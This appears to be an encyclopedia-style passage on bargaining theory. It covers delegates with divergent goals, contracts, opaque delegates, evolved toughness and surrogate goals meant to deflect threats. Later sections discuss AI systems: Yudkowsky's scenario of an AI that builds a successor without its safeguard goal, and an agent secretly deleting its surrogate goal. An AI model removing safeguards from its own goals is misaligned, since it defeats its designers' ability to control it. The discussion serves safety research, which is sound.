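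Limits on reports also matter for threats, because parties can lie about what a breakdown would mean to them. In the harm example, suppose an arbitrator applies Nash's rule with threats to whatever the parties report. Party 2 can then claim to care little about its boat and get the same better terms as if it had really stopped caring. It would still protect the boat, unlike a party that had stopped caring, although buying a lock might reveal the lie. Party 1 can likewise gain by pretending to be spiteful. The arbitrator could prevent both lies by valuing the boat at its market price and ignoring any reported spite. But an owner who truly values the boat at less than its market price would then have to concede more than its real preferences would require.

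## Delegates with different goals, and preferences shaped by selection

Instead of lying about its goals, a party (the principal) could send a delegate to the talks whose goals really do differ from its own. The economist Thomas Schelling made the classic case for this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A principal often can't commit itself to refusing an offer or carrying out a threat, because everyone can see that it would want to back down when the time came. A delegate with other incentives may not want to back down. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes giving a delegate irreversible instructions as a way for the principal to commit to a strategy.

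In the harm example, party 1 can't credibly threaten to damage party 2's boat, because after a breakdown it would rather have 0 than −1. Suppose it hands this decision to a delegate, covers the cost of 1, and promises the delegate a further 0.1 for doing the damage if the talks fail. The delegate would then carry out the threat, so the disagreement point becomes (−1.1, −4). The Nash solution gives party 1 6.45, nearly as much as the 6.5 it would get if it could bind itself. If the talks succeed, party 1 never pays the 0.1. For this to work, party 1 must be unable to call the delegate off, and party 2 must know about the arrangement.

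A principal can also send a delegate to bargain. Lamprecht and Thum (2022), in *Opacity in Bargaining over Public Good Provision*, write that in the usual version of Schelling's idea, a tough delegate gets a better deal by rejecting the worst of the offers the principal would have accepted.

### Delegates who bargain from a fixed disagreement point

In the division example, a risk-neutral delegate who cares about party 1's share raises that share from a third to a half, just as a false report of risk neutrality does. But the delegate really is risk-neutral, so party 2 has no lie to expose.

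Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, summarises two earlier papers on this case. In one, S. R. Jones (1989) modelled two principals who appoint delegates to divide two private goods under the Nash solution, with both disagreement utilities fixed at zero. Jones found that delegation can never make both principals better off than bargaining in person, because they would reach their utility frontier without delegates.

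In 1992, Dallas Burtraw extended Crawford and Varian's result to a broader class of utility functions. With more kinds of delegate to choose from, there are many equilibria instead of one, much as when parties can falsely claim to like risk.

### Two nations and a public good

Segendorff's own model lets the delegates' goals affect the disagreement point as well. Two nations each have one unit of resources. Each can spend it on a private good that benefits only its own citizens, such as health care, or on a public good that benefits both nations, such as cutting carbon emissions. If the nations contribute x₁ and x₂ to the public good, a citizen of nation 1 has utility

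θ ln(1 − x₁) + x₁ + x₂,

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures the citizen's taste for the private good. Such a citizen would like nation 1 to contribute 1 − θ, whatever nation 2 does. At that point a little more of the private good is worth exactly as much to the citizen as a little more of the public good. If each nation follows its own principal's wishes, both contribute too little, because neither counts the benefit to the other.

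The principal in each nation, who may stand for a decisive voter, appoints a citizen to negotiate. This delegate earns a fixed wage and so judges an agreement by personal taste, like any other citizen. The two delegates then agree on the Nash solution for their own utility functions. Segendorff compares two arrangements:

- Weak delegation: if the talks fail, the delegates report back and the principals decide what their nations contribute.
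- Strong delegation: if the talks fail, each delegate decides. This could happen if everyone knows that overruling the delegate would cost more than it was worth, for instance because it would set off a political crisis.

In the symmetric example, both principals have θ = 0.2.

| Arrangement | Delegates' θ | Each nation's contribution | Payoff per principal | Payoff if the talks fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
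| No bargaining | – | 0.80 | 1.2781 | – |
| Bargaining in person | – | 0.90 | 1.3395 | 1.2781 |
| Weak delegation | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.3268 | 1.2781 |
| Strong delegation | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.2227 | 0.86 |

Under both arrangements, the principals choose delegates who care less about the public good than they do. Under strong delegation, the chosen delegates care so little about it that the two nations agree to contribute less than they would have without talks.

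To see why a principal would do this, suppose that nation 2's principal bargains in person and nation 1 sends a delegate with θ = 0.5 and full authority. If the talks fail, the delegate will contribute only 0.5, whereas the principal would have contributed 0.8. Nation 2 now has more to lose from a breakdown, so it agrees to contribute 0.92 instead of 0.90. Nation 1's contribution falls from 0.90 to 0.69. Nation 1's principal would have preferred to contribute 0.8, but the extra health care and nation 2's extra contribution more than make up for the shortfall.

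Segendorff traces the effect to three changes. The new delegate lowers the other side's disagreement utility, as a threat does. The new delegate also values the private good more, and so needs more in return for each contribution. Finally, the delegate's utility function is more concave, which the Nash solution penalises, but the first two changes outweigh this disadvantage to nation 1. Unlike party 1 in the harm example, this delegate doesn't need to be bound to the threat, because the delegate prefers to contribute little after a breakdown.

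The same reasoning applies to nation 2. If each principal can either bargain in person or send the delegate from the table above, their payoffs are as follows, with nation 1's first:

| Who sends a delegate | Weak delegation (θ = 0.28) | Strong delegation (θ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1.340, 1.340 | 1.340, 1.340 |
| nation 1 only | 1.355, 1.316 | 1.380, 1.099 |
| both | 1.327, 1.327 | 1.223, 1.223 |

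Each principal gets more by sending a delegate, whatever the other does, yet both would get more if neither sent one than if both did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Strong delegation makes the temptation to send a delegate larger and the joint loss much larger.

Under weak delegation, neither principal ends up worse off in equilibrium than without talks, because a principal can always bargain in person, and the disagreement point is then the same as having no talks. Bargaining in person does not give this protection under strong delegation, because the other nation's delegate still decides what that nation contributes after a breakdown. Segendorff proves that under strong delegation both principals are worse off than with no talks whenever the equilibrium is in pure strategies and neither has chosen the most extreme delegate available. The ranking in the example is the same when the principals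 differ. With θ of 0.3 and 0.2, they get 1.206 and 1.262 when they bargain in person, but 1.057 and 1.106 under strong delegation.

Both principals would therefore prefer to make the breakdown decision themselves. In a follow-up paper in the same thesis, Segendorff lets them choose how much authority to delegate. In equilibrium they appoint delegates with relatively little interest in the public good and give them full authority, so two nations may end up with strong delegation even though it is bad for both. Segendorff concedes that the results depend on the utility function, chosen to keep the model simple.

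Elections can have a similar effect. Lamprecht and Thum report a model by Buchholz, Haupt and Peters in which voters in two countries elect the governments that will negotiate over pollution. When pollution affects both countries equally wherever it arises, voters elect governments that don't value the environment at all. The median voter could do better if the governments never negotiated, because voters would then have no reason to elect a government so unlike themselves.

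### Paying a delegate for failure

A principal can create the right incentives with a contract instead of looking for a delegate with suitable tastes. Kirstein (2024), in *Strategic delegation in Nash bargaining*, analyses contracts that pay the delegate a percentage of what the principal's side wins in an agreement, and a bonus if there is no agreement. The best such contract combines a small percentage with a large bonus.

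For example, suppose two parties are dividing 10 units of money, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Party 1 pays its delegate 5% of whatever the delegate wins, or 0.4 if the talks fail. Since 5% of 8 is 0.4, the delegate won't accept less than 8. That leaves 2 units to bargain over, and the Nash solution splits them equally, so the delegate wins 9. Party 1 pays the delegate 0.45 and keeps 8.55, compared with the 5 it would have got by bargaining in person. If party 1 offered the 5% without the 0.4 payment, the delegate would win only 5 and party 1 would keep 4.75.

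The delegate's percentage of the winnings should be small, because the least the delegate will accept is the bonus divided by that percentage. With the same bonus but half the winnings, the delegate would accept as little as 0.8 and win 5.4, of which party 1 would keep 2.7.

Kirstein also finds that the delegate's bargaining skill doesn't affect the best contract. In the example, a bonus of 0.495 would raise the delegate's minimum to 9.9, leaving so little to bargain over that skill would hardly matter. An average bargainer would win 9.95, and one skilled enough to take three quarters of what remained would win 9.975. Hiring a delegate isn't always worthwhile, and Kirstein derives the condition under which it is. Here, a delegate who demanded 5 units or more for the job couldn't be worth hiring, since party 1 can get 5 by itself.

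Under such a contract, the delegate gets 0.45 from an agreement and 0.4 if the talks fail, so it has little reason to care whether they succeed. Party 2 could also secretly pay the delegate 0.5 to accept an equal split. The delegate would then get 0.75, and party 2 would keep 4.5 instead of 1. If party 2 hires a delegate under the same contract, each delegate demands at least 8 of the 10 units, the talks fail, and each principal loses the 0.4 it owes its delegate.

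Even one such delegate can cause a breakdown if the principal doesn't know how much the other side is willing to pay. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* studies a seller who commits an intermediary to a minimum price and pays a commission on anything above it. The seller can gain substantially, but loses the sale whenever the minimum is more than the good is worth to the buyer. The best contract also depends on what the intermediary's effort goes into. If it goes into driving a hard bargain, a seller who sets a higher minimum price offers a lower commission, and vice versa, but there is no such trade-off if it goes into finding buyers.

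Delegation need not harm the two principals if they can use richer contracts. Segendorff describes a 1991 result by Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai, who allowed a broad class of payment schemes. They showed that two principals can then make any cooperative outcome of the original game the only equilibrium in which nobody relies on an empty threat. The principals in Segendorff's model can't do this because they choose only a delegate's tastes and authority.

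### What happens when people use delegates

Laboratory evidence comes mostly from the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder either accepts or rejects the offer, with rejection leaving both with nothing. If both cared only about money, the responder would accept any positive offer and the proposer would keep nearly everything. However, *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that proposers offer about 40–50% on average, and responders reject almost every offer well below 20%.

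In *Strategic delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) let the proposer or the responder in an ultimatum game use a delegate. Proposers who used delegates got a larger share, whether delegation was compulsory or optional. Schelling's argument about commitment can't explain this, because a proposer who makes a final offer is already committed to it. Responders may have been unable to blame the proposer for a low offer that a delegate had made, or unwilling to punish the delegate by rejecting it.

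Responders, by contrast, received a smaller share when they used a delegate whose incentives the proposer couldn't observe. Proposers seem to have expected the delegate to be more willing than the responder to accept a tough offer. So using a delegate can weaken a party if its opponent has to guess the delegate's goals and assumes the delegate wants a deal on any terms.

Sutan and Vranceanu (2015), in *Lying about Delegation*, tested whether the delegate has to play a real part. In their experiment with 255 participants in Dijon, proposers divided 200 units by offering responders either 80 or 30. A proposer could let a delegate choose, or could choose the low offer and blame it on a delegate, who received 10 units for taking the blame. Many proposers lied, and responders accepted low offers more readily when such lies were possible. In a version where delegates could refuse to take the blame,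 a fifth of them did. Yet responders accepted the low offer most often in that version, perhaps because the delegate's right to refuse made the proposer's story easier to believe.

These experiments concern blame more than commitment, so they are weak evidence for or against Schelling's argument.

### Hidden contracts

In the models of Segendorff and Kirstein, each side knows the other delegate's incentives before the talks begin. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) asks whether a contract is still of any use if nobody else can see it. Katz finds that it is not if two conditions hold and everyone knows they hold. First, there must be a contract that solves the ordinary problems of employing someone, such as making the delegate work hard. Second, the principal and delegate must have the same preferences about income and effort.

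Suppose party 2 proposes a division of 10 units in an ultimatum game, and party 1 hires a delegate who will reject anything below 8. If party 2 can see the contract, it does best to offer 8. If it can't, its offer can't depend on the contract, and party 1 would want the delegate to accept even an offer of 1. Party 1 therefore has no reason to write the tough contract, and because party 2 can work this out, it has no reason to offer more.

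Party 1 needs a contract that party 2 can see and that party 1 can't secretly change. If party 1 can privately replace the contract it shows, party 2 learns little from it about what the delegate will do.

Katz adds that the two conditions usually fail. A principal may have to give a delegate a share of the winnings to make the delegate work hard, or limit that share because the delegate dislikes risk. These terms also affect how the delegate bargains, and an opponent who understands the business can predict them without seeing the contract. A hidden contract can then work as a commitment, but only as a side effect of terms chosen for other reasons. The principal still can't secretly make the delegate as tough as Kirstein's contract would and expect the opponent to concede.

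### Choosing a delegate whom nobody can read

A principal may gain by making a delegate's goals hard to observe. In *Equilibrium opacity in ultimatum‐offer bargaining* (Konrad and Thum, 2020), a buyer and a seller know each other's valuations exactly. Each can appoint a delegate whose valuation is higher or lower than the principal's by the same amount, with equal probability, so the delegate is no tougher than the principal on average.

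Suppose an asset is worth 10 to the buyer and 4 to the seller, and the buyer makes a final offer. If the seller decides in person, the buyer offers 4 and the seller gains nothing. Now suppose the seller appoints a delegate whose minimum price is equally likely to be 2 or 6, and nobody knows which. The buyer can offer 6 and gain 4 for certain, or offer 2 and gain 8 half the time. Both offers gain the buyer 4 on average. If the two possible minimums are slightly closer together, with the higher one just under 6, the buyer does better by offering the higher one. The seller then gains almost 2, a third of the total surplus.

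Too much uncertainty about the delegate's minimum price backfires. If the minimum is equally likely to be 1 or 7, offering 7 guarantees the buyer a gain of 3, while offering 1 gains 4.5 on average. The buyer therefore offers 1. Half the time there is no sale, and the other half the delegate sells an asset worth 4 for 1.

Lamprecht and Thum suggest that a politician without a track record would make such a delegate. Negotiators who know each other from earlier talks can guess one another's values and career worries, but they can't guess a newcomer's. A government can also create uncertainty by leaving the decision to a group whose process is unpredictable.

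This is consistent with the argument about hidden contracts, because the buyer in this model knows how uncertain the delegate's valuation is and responds to that. If the buyer believed the delegate was an exact copy of the seller, the offer would still be 4. The seller also gains less from an opaque delegate than from a visibly tough one, since a delegate known to reject anything below 9.9 would win almost the whole surplus.

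How much the two parties lose in total depends on what they are bargaining over. For a fixed surplus, Konrad and Thum find several equilibria when both sides use opaque delegates, and in some of them the talks may fail. Lamprecht and Thum apply the idea to a public good whose quantity is part of the deal. In equilibrium, the parties always agree, but on too little of the good. Total welfare is at least as high when both sides use opaque delegates as when only the responder does.

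### Preferences that spread because they win bargains

A party can have goals that help it in bargaining even if nobody chose them for that purpose. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a way of studying this that economists now call the indirect evolutionary approach:

1. People meet at random and act on whatever preferences they have.
2. Each ends up with a material payoff, such as money or food.
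3. The preferences of those with higher material payoffs become more common, through inheritance or because others imitate successful people.

The material payoff corresponds to the original goal and a person's preferences to the adopted goal, but no principal chooses those preferences. In Güth and Yaari's example, a taste for reciprocity survived in a population whose members knew each other's preferences.

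In *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, Heifetz and Segev (2004) apply the approach to buyers and sellers. In their model, a tough seller comes to feel during the talks that the good is worth more than it really is, and a tough buyer that it is worth less. The other side notices the toughness and adjusts, which can raise the tough bargainer's actual payoff. For an important class of bargaining procedures, the population ends up moderately tough.

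Heifetz, Segev and Talley (2004) give a numerical example in *Market Design with Endogenous Preferences*. A buyer and a seller each value a good at some amount between 0 and 1, with all amounts equally likely, and each knows only their own value. Both name a price at the same time, and they trade if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Even without toughness, each shades their price in their own favour, so they trade only if the good is worth at least 0.25 more to the buyer than to the seller.

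A seller with a toughness of 0.1 behaves as if the good were worth 0.1 more than it is. Judged by true valuations, the average results are:

| Who has a toughness of 0.1 | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Chance of a trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.070 | 0.070 | 28% |
| seller only | 0.074 | 0.051 | 23% |
| both | 0.054 | 0.054 | 18% |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Toughness raises a trader's own average gain whether or not the other side is tough, but when both are tough, they lose 23% of the total gains that neutral traders would have made. Toughness stops rising at 0.1 on each side because a tougher trader would lose too many trades. Against a neutral buyer, a seller with a toughness of 0.3 gains only 0.065, less than a neutral seller would.

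Rewarding agreements makes bargainers tougher still. Suppose a government pays both traders a subsidy whenever they trade, and funds it with a tax that doesn't depend on whether they trade. With neutral traders, a subsidy of 1/6 to each is enough to secure every worthwhile trade. When preferences adapt, the subsidy has to be 1/3, because a larger prize makes toughness more profitable, and each side's toughness rises from 0.1 to about 0.17. Heifetz and colleagues mention international aid that depends on settling a conflict as a real example.

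People show something like this toughness in the endowment effect, the tendency to demand much more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. Huck, Kirchsteiger and Oechssler (2003), in *Learning to Like What You Have*, argue that the effect exists because it strengthens a person's position in trades between two people, and show that some of it survives in the long run under a general class of evolutionary processes. The effect is well documented, but that doesn't show that bargaining produced it. *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (2017) applies similar reasoning to international conflict, where irrational toughness also leads to better bargains but makes wasteful fights more frequent.

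### Selection when preferences are hidden

These results depend on the other side noticing a bargainer's toughness. If buyers can't notice it, a seller who overvalues the good gets the same offers as one who doesn't, but asks for the wrong price and loses some profitable trades. Neutral preferences would therefore spread in a population of tough traders, because a neutral newcomer would benefit from the concessions that buyers make to sellers in general without losing those trades.

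Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya analysed the general case in 2007. They found that if people meet at random and can't observe each other's preferences, a stable population must behave as in a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs. Each person acts as if they cared only about their own material payoff, given what everyone else does. This parallels Katz's result that a principal gains nothing from secretly hiring a tough delegate. A hidden taste for toughness likewise gives its owner no advantage, so selection doesn't favour it.

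Requiring a bargaining outcome to be a Nash equilibrium still leaves many possible divisions. Suppose every responder in the ultimatum game would reject less than half, and every proposer therefore offers half. No proposer can gain by offering less. A responder who would secretly accept less earns the same as the others, since nobody makes a low offer. Selection therefore doesn't remove the taste for rejecting low offers as long as proposers never make them. If proposers occasionally make low offers by mistake, the more accepting responders earn slightly more and may gradually replace the others. As they do, proposers can start to offer less.

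In the laboratory, experience doesn't seem to lead people in that direction. Güth and Kocher describe an experiment in which participants played 100 rounds of the ultimatum game with randomly changing partners, so that nobody could build a reputation. Proposers and responders quickly settled on equal shares. In a review of many repeated experiments, people accepted low offers less often as they gained experience. A hundred rounds are too few for selection to change anyone's underlying preferences. The participants may have brought their dislike of low offers from everyday life, where people often deal with others who know them and can learn what they will refuse.

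## Surrogate goals that draw threats away from what an agent values

Spite, toughness and stubborn delegates can each win a party a larger share, but when both sides use them, failed talks become more common or more damaging. A surrogate goal is instead meant to leave the shares as they are and make failed talks less harmful. The target of a threat adds a goal that can be violated without setting back its original goal, and cares about this new goal as much as about the thing a threatener would otherwise attack. The threatener can then threaten to violate the surrogate goal instead. If the talks fail and the threatener carries out this threat, the target loses nothing it originally valued.

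*Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a reading list from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems, credits the idea of surrogate goals to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Baumann coined the name and first published the idea in 2017, with the example of Alice, who wants money but cares even more about staying alive. Bob may threaten to kill her unless she pays. So Alice comes to care strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across, and Bob can now threaten to make one instead. She may still pay, but if she refuses and Bob carries out this threat, he makes a sphere and she stays alive.

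In the harm example, party 1 threatens to pay 1 to damage party 2's boat, a loss of 4 for party 2. Suppose party 2 adopts a goal that also assigns a loss of 4 to party 1 burning 1 unit of its own money after party 2 refuses a demand. Measured by this goal, either threat gives the disagreement point (−1, −4), so the agreement stays at (6.5, 3.5). If bargaining breaks down after a threat to burn money, party 1 burns the money and the boat is undamaged.

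| Outcome | Party 1 | Party 2, adopted goal | Party 2, original goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 6.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Breakdown, party 1 damages the boat | −1 | −4 | −4 |
| Breakdown, party 1 burns 1 unit | −1 | −4 | 0 |

If the talks fail one time in ten, the surrogate goal raises party 2's expected payoff, measured by its original goal, from 2.75 to 3.15, while party 1 expects 5.75 either way. Party 2 would have expected 4.5 without any threat, so the surrogate goal recovers less than a quarter of its loss. Baumann accepts that surrogate goals don't stop extortion or keep an extortionist from growing more powerful. They help most when the threatened harm is far larger than anything the target could give up to avoid it, as with a threat to Alice's life.

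A surrogate goal also has a smaller downside than ceasing to care about the boat, because party 2 would still buy a lock for the boat. If party 1 doesn't believe party 2 has the surrogate goal, it threatens the boat and party 2 concedes, as it would have without the surrogate goal.

### Keeping the goal out of ordinary decisions

An agent that hated the burning of money in general might waste resources on preventing it when nobody was making a threat. To avoid this, Baumann suggests making the agent hate something that almost never exists, such as a sphere of one exact size, perhaps at a particular temperature. Alternatively, the goal can stay inactive until somebody makes a threat, as in the example, where Party 2 minds the burning only after it has refused a demand.

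A dormant goal requires the agent to recognise threats, which is hard because threats can resemble ordinary trade. A supplier who will sell elsewhere unless the price rises may be threatening the buyer or have a better offer.

If the agent can recognise threats reliably, it could even adopt an aversion to something it actually wants. For example, party 2 might count a 1-unit donation from party 1 to a cause party 2 supports as a loss of 4, so that carrying out the threat would do some good. Baumann considers this variant particularly brittle. If the aversion became active at the wrong time, party 2 would oppose donations it used to want.

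### Threats against both goals at once

The surrogate goal must be separate from the original one. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, Bob could violate both goals by killing her. Even if the goals are separate, a threatener may threaten both.

If party 2 adds up its losses, party 1 can threaten to both burn 1 unit and damage the boat. Carrying out this threat would make party 1 lose 2 and party 2 lose 8. The agreement would be (8, 2), and the boat would be at risk again, so party 2 would be worse off than without a surrogate goal. Party 2 can prevent this by counting a loss of 4 whether party 1 does one of these things or both. Doing both would then increase party 1's loss without putting more pressure on party 2.

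Baumann instead suggests a surrogate goal with no upper limit, such as an aversion that grows with the size of the sphere. A threatener who wanted to raise the stakes would then make a bigger sphere instead of threatening Alice's life. This protects the original goal but can leave the agent with a worse deal. If party 2 counted every burned unit as another loss of 4, party 1 could get (8, 2) by threatening to burn 2 units. Party 2 would be no worse off only if party 1 could already have made an equally large threat against something party 2 originally valued.

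### Making the goal credible

Threats depend on what the threatener believes, so a target could pretend to have a surrogate goal and then ignore any threat against it. The threatener has good reason to doubt any such claim, because a successful bluff would benefit the target so much. The incentive reverses once the target actually adopts the goal, since an agent that truly hates burned money would rather nobody knew. Baumann therefore points out that it is easier to announce the change before making it.

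Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018) describes a conflict between making a surrogate goal credible and keeping it from interfering with the agent's other goals. We learn what agents value largely by watching what they do. For example, we infer that people want to live because they take care to avoid death. But an agent with a well-designed surrogate goal never acts on it unless threatened, so its ordinary behavior gives others no evidence of the goal. The agent could devote resources to the goal to convince them, but the design was supposed to avoid that kind of waste.

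Observers also judge individuals by the group they belong to. In a fight, your opponent aims for your face because nearly everybody dislikes being hit there. If you said you minded a light tap on the chest even more, nobody would believe you unless much of the population felt the same way. This may partly explain why people rarely seem to have surrogate goals. Baumann mentions anger at the burning of flags or holy books as a possible example. On this interpretation, which he calls debatable, the object stands in for the success of a country or a religion.

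Side effects are a problem in the same example, because a punch may knock you out and end the fight, but a tap can't. To leave the threatener's position unchanged, you would sometimes have to act as if a tap had knocked you out, and it would be hard to convince others that you would.

Advanced AI systems may be able to make a surrogate goal credible more easily. Developers could give a system the goal from the start, and other parties might be able to check it by inspecting or simulating the system. As with a delegate's contract, they would also need to know that nobody had secretly changed the goal.

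### Keeping threats equally attractive

Ideally, a surrogate goal makes threats neither more nor less profitable, a property that Baumann calls threatener-neutrality. If the surrogate threat is less profitable than the original one, the threatener will ignore it.

Party 2 could try to gain more by caring less about everything that party 1 might attack. If it counted either the damage or the burning as a loss of only 2, party 1 would get 5.5 instead of 6.5. But, as when party 2 stops caring about its boat, party 1 might punish the change by damaging something party 2 originally valued. Baumann doesn't regard this risk as a decisive argument against measures that hurt threateners, such as a commitment never to give in. A target that wants to use such measures might first adopt a surrogate goal, so that threateners direct any punishment at the surrogate.

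A surrogate goal that makes threats more profitable has a more direct drawback. If party 2 counted the burning as a loss of 6, party 1 would get 7.5 and party 2 would give up another unit in every agreement. But if both threats carry exactly equal losses, party 1 has no reason to prefer the harmless one, so party 2 may want to offer a small premium. If it counts the burning as a loss of 4.1, the agreement becomes (6.55, 3.45). Party 2 gives up 0.05 in each agreement and saves 4 in each breakdown, so the premium is worthwhile if more than about 1.2% of talks fail. A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk allows for such a premium, partly to compensate threateners for the risk that the surrogate goal isn't genuine.

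A surrogate goal that matches the original threat well may stop matching it when circumstances change. Suppose party 2 buys a lock that raises party 1's cost of damaging the boat to 3. Party 1 would then get only 5.5 by threatening the boat, but it would still get 6.5 by threatening to burn 1 unit, so the lock would not improve party 2's bargaining outcome. Likewise, better mining technology could make platinum spheres cheap. Baumann therefore proposes that the surrogate goal depend on the circumstances. For example, party 2 could count burned money as a loss of 4 only if party 1 burns as much as it would cost to damage the boat. Party 2 would have to know that cost, which perhaps only party 1 knows.

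### When the threatener has private information

Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models this problem with a simple game:

1. The target either pays R to the threatener, which ends the game, or refuses.
2. After a refusal, the threatener either does nothing, which leaves both with 0, or carries out the threat. In that case the target loses T and the threatener gets θ, a payoff only the threatener knows.

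The payoff θ is negative if carrying out the threat leaves the threatener worse off overall, and positive if, say, a reputation for ruthlessness outweighs the losses. The threatener carries out the threat when θ is at least 0, so the target should pay if R is less than T times the probability that the threat is carried out. If T is 4 and R is 1.5, the target should pay when it thinks that probability is above 37.5%.

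Now let θₒ be the threatener's payoff from carrying out a threat against the original goal, and θₛ its payoff from carrying out one against the surrogate goal. The threatener picks the threat with the higher payoff. If it carries out its threat with probability p, the surrogate goal saves the target, on average,

p × T × P(θₛ > θₒ).

But a threat that costs less to carry out also improves the threatener's bargaining position. Under the Nash solution, each unit of cost that the surrogate saves the threatener raises the target's payment by α/2 units, where α measures the threat's credibility from 0 to 1. The target's expected loss of bargaining power is therefore α/2 times the average of θₛ − θₒ, counting negative differences as 0.

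In Baumann's example, θₒ and θₛ are independent and normally distributed, with means of 0 and μ respectively and a standard deviation of 1. A higher μ makes the surrogate goal more attractive to threaten. The last two columns below give the target's net gain for harms T of 4 and 20, if α is 1/2 and p is 1/20.

| μ | Chance of deflection | Measure of lost bargaining power | Net gain if T = 4 | Net gain if T = 20 |
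|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 24% | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 | −0.04 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 76% | 1.20 | −0.15 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 92% | 2.05 | −0.33 | 0.41 |

When μ is 0, the two threats are equally attractive on average, and the surrogate goal deflects only half of all threats. The target already loses some bargaining power, because the threatener can now choose whichever threat happens to be easier for it. Raising μ to 2 deflects 92% of threats but more than triples that loss. Without private information, making the surrogate threat very slightly more attractive would have deflected all threats.

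With these normal distributions, a very unattractive surrogate goal always brings a small net gain, because the threatener rarely chooses it and saves little when it does. Baumann's conclusion that a surrogate goal may not be worthwhile at any level of attractiveness is therefore not strictly true here. But with T at 4, the largest possible gain is about 0.003, which would hardly justify the effort of making the goal credible. With a harm of 20, a moderately attractive surrogate is clearly worth having.

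A threatener may also be unsure how much the target cares about the new goal, even if neither side has secrets. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, shows how much of a problem this uncertainty can be. Suppose x measures how vulnerable a goal is to threats, and the threatener's utility from threatening it is 1 − 1/x. Threatening a goal that the target hardly cares about is then very bad for the threatener, while extreme vulnerability adds little to the threatener's utility.

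Suppose the threatener knows that the original goal has a vulnerability of 1, but its estimate of the surrogate's vulnerability is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the vulnerability is normally distributed. If that logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the surrogate must be about 2.7 times as vulnerable as the original goal on average before the threatener prefers it. With a standard deviation of 2, it must be about 55 times as vulnerable. However, uncertainty makes no difference if the threatener cares only about average vulnerability, and it makes the surrogate more attractive if the threatener profits disproportionately from very vulnerable targets. Baumann leaves open which case is realistic.

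### Would an agent keep its surrogate goal?

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, independently considered a similar idea and rejected it. The concern was an AI system that contains a full description V of what humans value. If a fault reversed the sign of its goals, the system would seek the worst possible outcome under V. An extortionist could also threaten to bring that outcome about. One apparent safeguard is to add a second goal, W, under which the worst possible event is a certain string of characters appearing on paper. A faulty system would then fill the universe with such papers, which is no worse than other ways of destroying everything, and extortionists would threaten to produce the papers.

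Yudkowsky objects that the system would notice that nobody would have a reason to make these papers if W weren't among its goals. By its own standards, it should therefore build a successor without W, which would remove the safeguard. A possible repair is to choose a harmless event that would sometimes happen anyway, so that deleting W wouldn't prevent it. W would also need a low enough weight that the system spent little effort preventing the event. Yudkowsky preferred not to give early systems a full description of human values, because that description would also identify the outcomes that humans fear most.

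Baumann agrees that a modified agent might want to delete its surrogate goal, or protect it by adopting yet another one, but doesn't consider the problem insurmountable. The agent could care about keeping its new goals for their own sake, though it isn't clear how to build this in without also blocking useful changes. Another answer relies on updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy that would have been best to choose in advance. Such an agent has no second goal to delete, because it takes surrogate threats seriously as part of a policy that serves its original goal.

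In the harm example, the problem also seems less serious for threats than for faults. If party 2 stopped caring about burned money and party 1 noticed, party 1 would go back to threatening the boat, which party 2 minds just as much. Party 2 would therefore gain only by deleting the goal in secret, so this is again a problem of credibility.

### Would the target bargain harder?

A surrogate goal makes bargaining breakdowns less harmful to the original goal, so a principal who knows that its agent has a surrogate goal may take more risks. Vojta Kovařík formalised this objection in 2021, and the Center on Long-Term Risk compares the problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to be less careful.

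Suppose party 2 sends a delegate and tells it either to accept 3.5 or to insist on 5. If the delegate insists, party 1 gives way with probability r, and otherwise the talks fail and party 1 carries out its threat. With the boat at stake, insisting is worthwhile if

5r − 4(1 − r) > 3.5, or r > 0.83.

When only party 1's money is at stake, party 2 loses nothing by its original goal if talks break down, so it does better by insisting than accepting if 5r > 3.5, or r > 0.7. If r is 0.8, the surrogate goal changes party 2's instructions from accepting to insisting, and party 1's expected payoff falls from 6.5 to 3.8. Party 1 would have done better by ignoring the surrogate goal and threatening the boat. If party 1 commits to that threat while party 2 commits to insisting, the boat may be damaged in talks that would have succeeded without the surrogate goal.

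Stubborn agents can spread without anyone planning it. Once surrogate threats are common, principals whose agents happen to be stubborn will do better than others, so more principals will use similar agents.

The usual reply is that an agent that already has the surrogate goal has no new reason to be stubborn, because it minds burned money as much as a damaged boat. The problem arises when somebody without that goal decides how hard to bargain. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore argues that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. Party 2 would have to give its delegate the surrogate goal and then let the delegate make every later decision about the talks, including what to demand.

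A contract could do something similar for a human delegate by giving them a share of the winnings and fining them the same amount for a damaged boat as for burned money. The delegate would then have no reason to follow a private request to be tougher. But party 2 could still pick a delegate known to be tough. The agenda leaves open whether full delegation to an agent with a verifiable surrogate goal would reassure the other side.

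### Many agents with surrogate goals

When several agents have surrogate goals, each agent's choice of goal affects how profitable it is to threaten the others. Suppose two people share a boat, and damaging it lowers a threatener's payoff by 1 and each owner's by 4. If one owner adopts an aversion to burned money and the other an aversion to platinum spheres, the threatener would need two surrogate threats to put pressure on both, each with its own loss, so it would do better to threaten the boat. The owners therefore need the same surrogate goal to draw threats away from the boat.

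Two neighbours with separate boats have the opposite problem. If both come to hate burned money, a threatener can put pressure on both by burning 1 unit, which is cheaper than damaging two boats, so they need different surrogate goals. Baumann concludes that agents would have to match original goals with surrogate goals so that any two agents' surrogate goals overlap as much as their original goals do.

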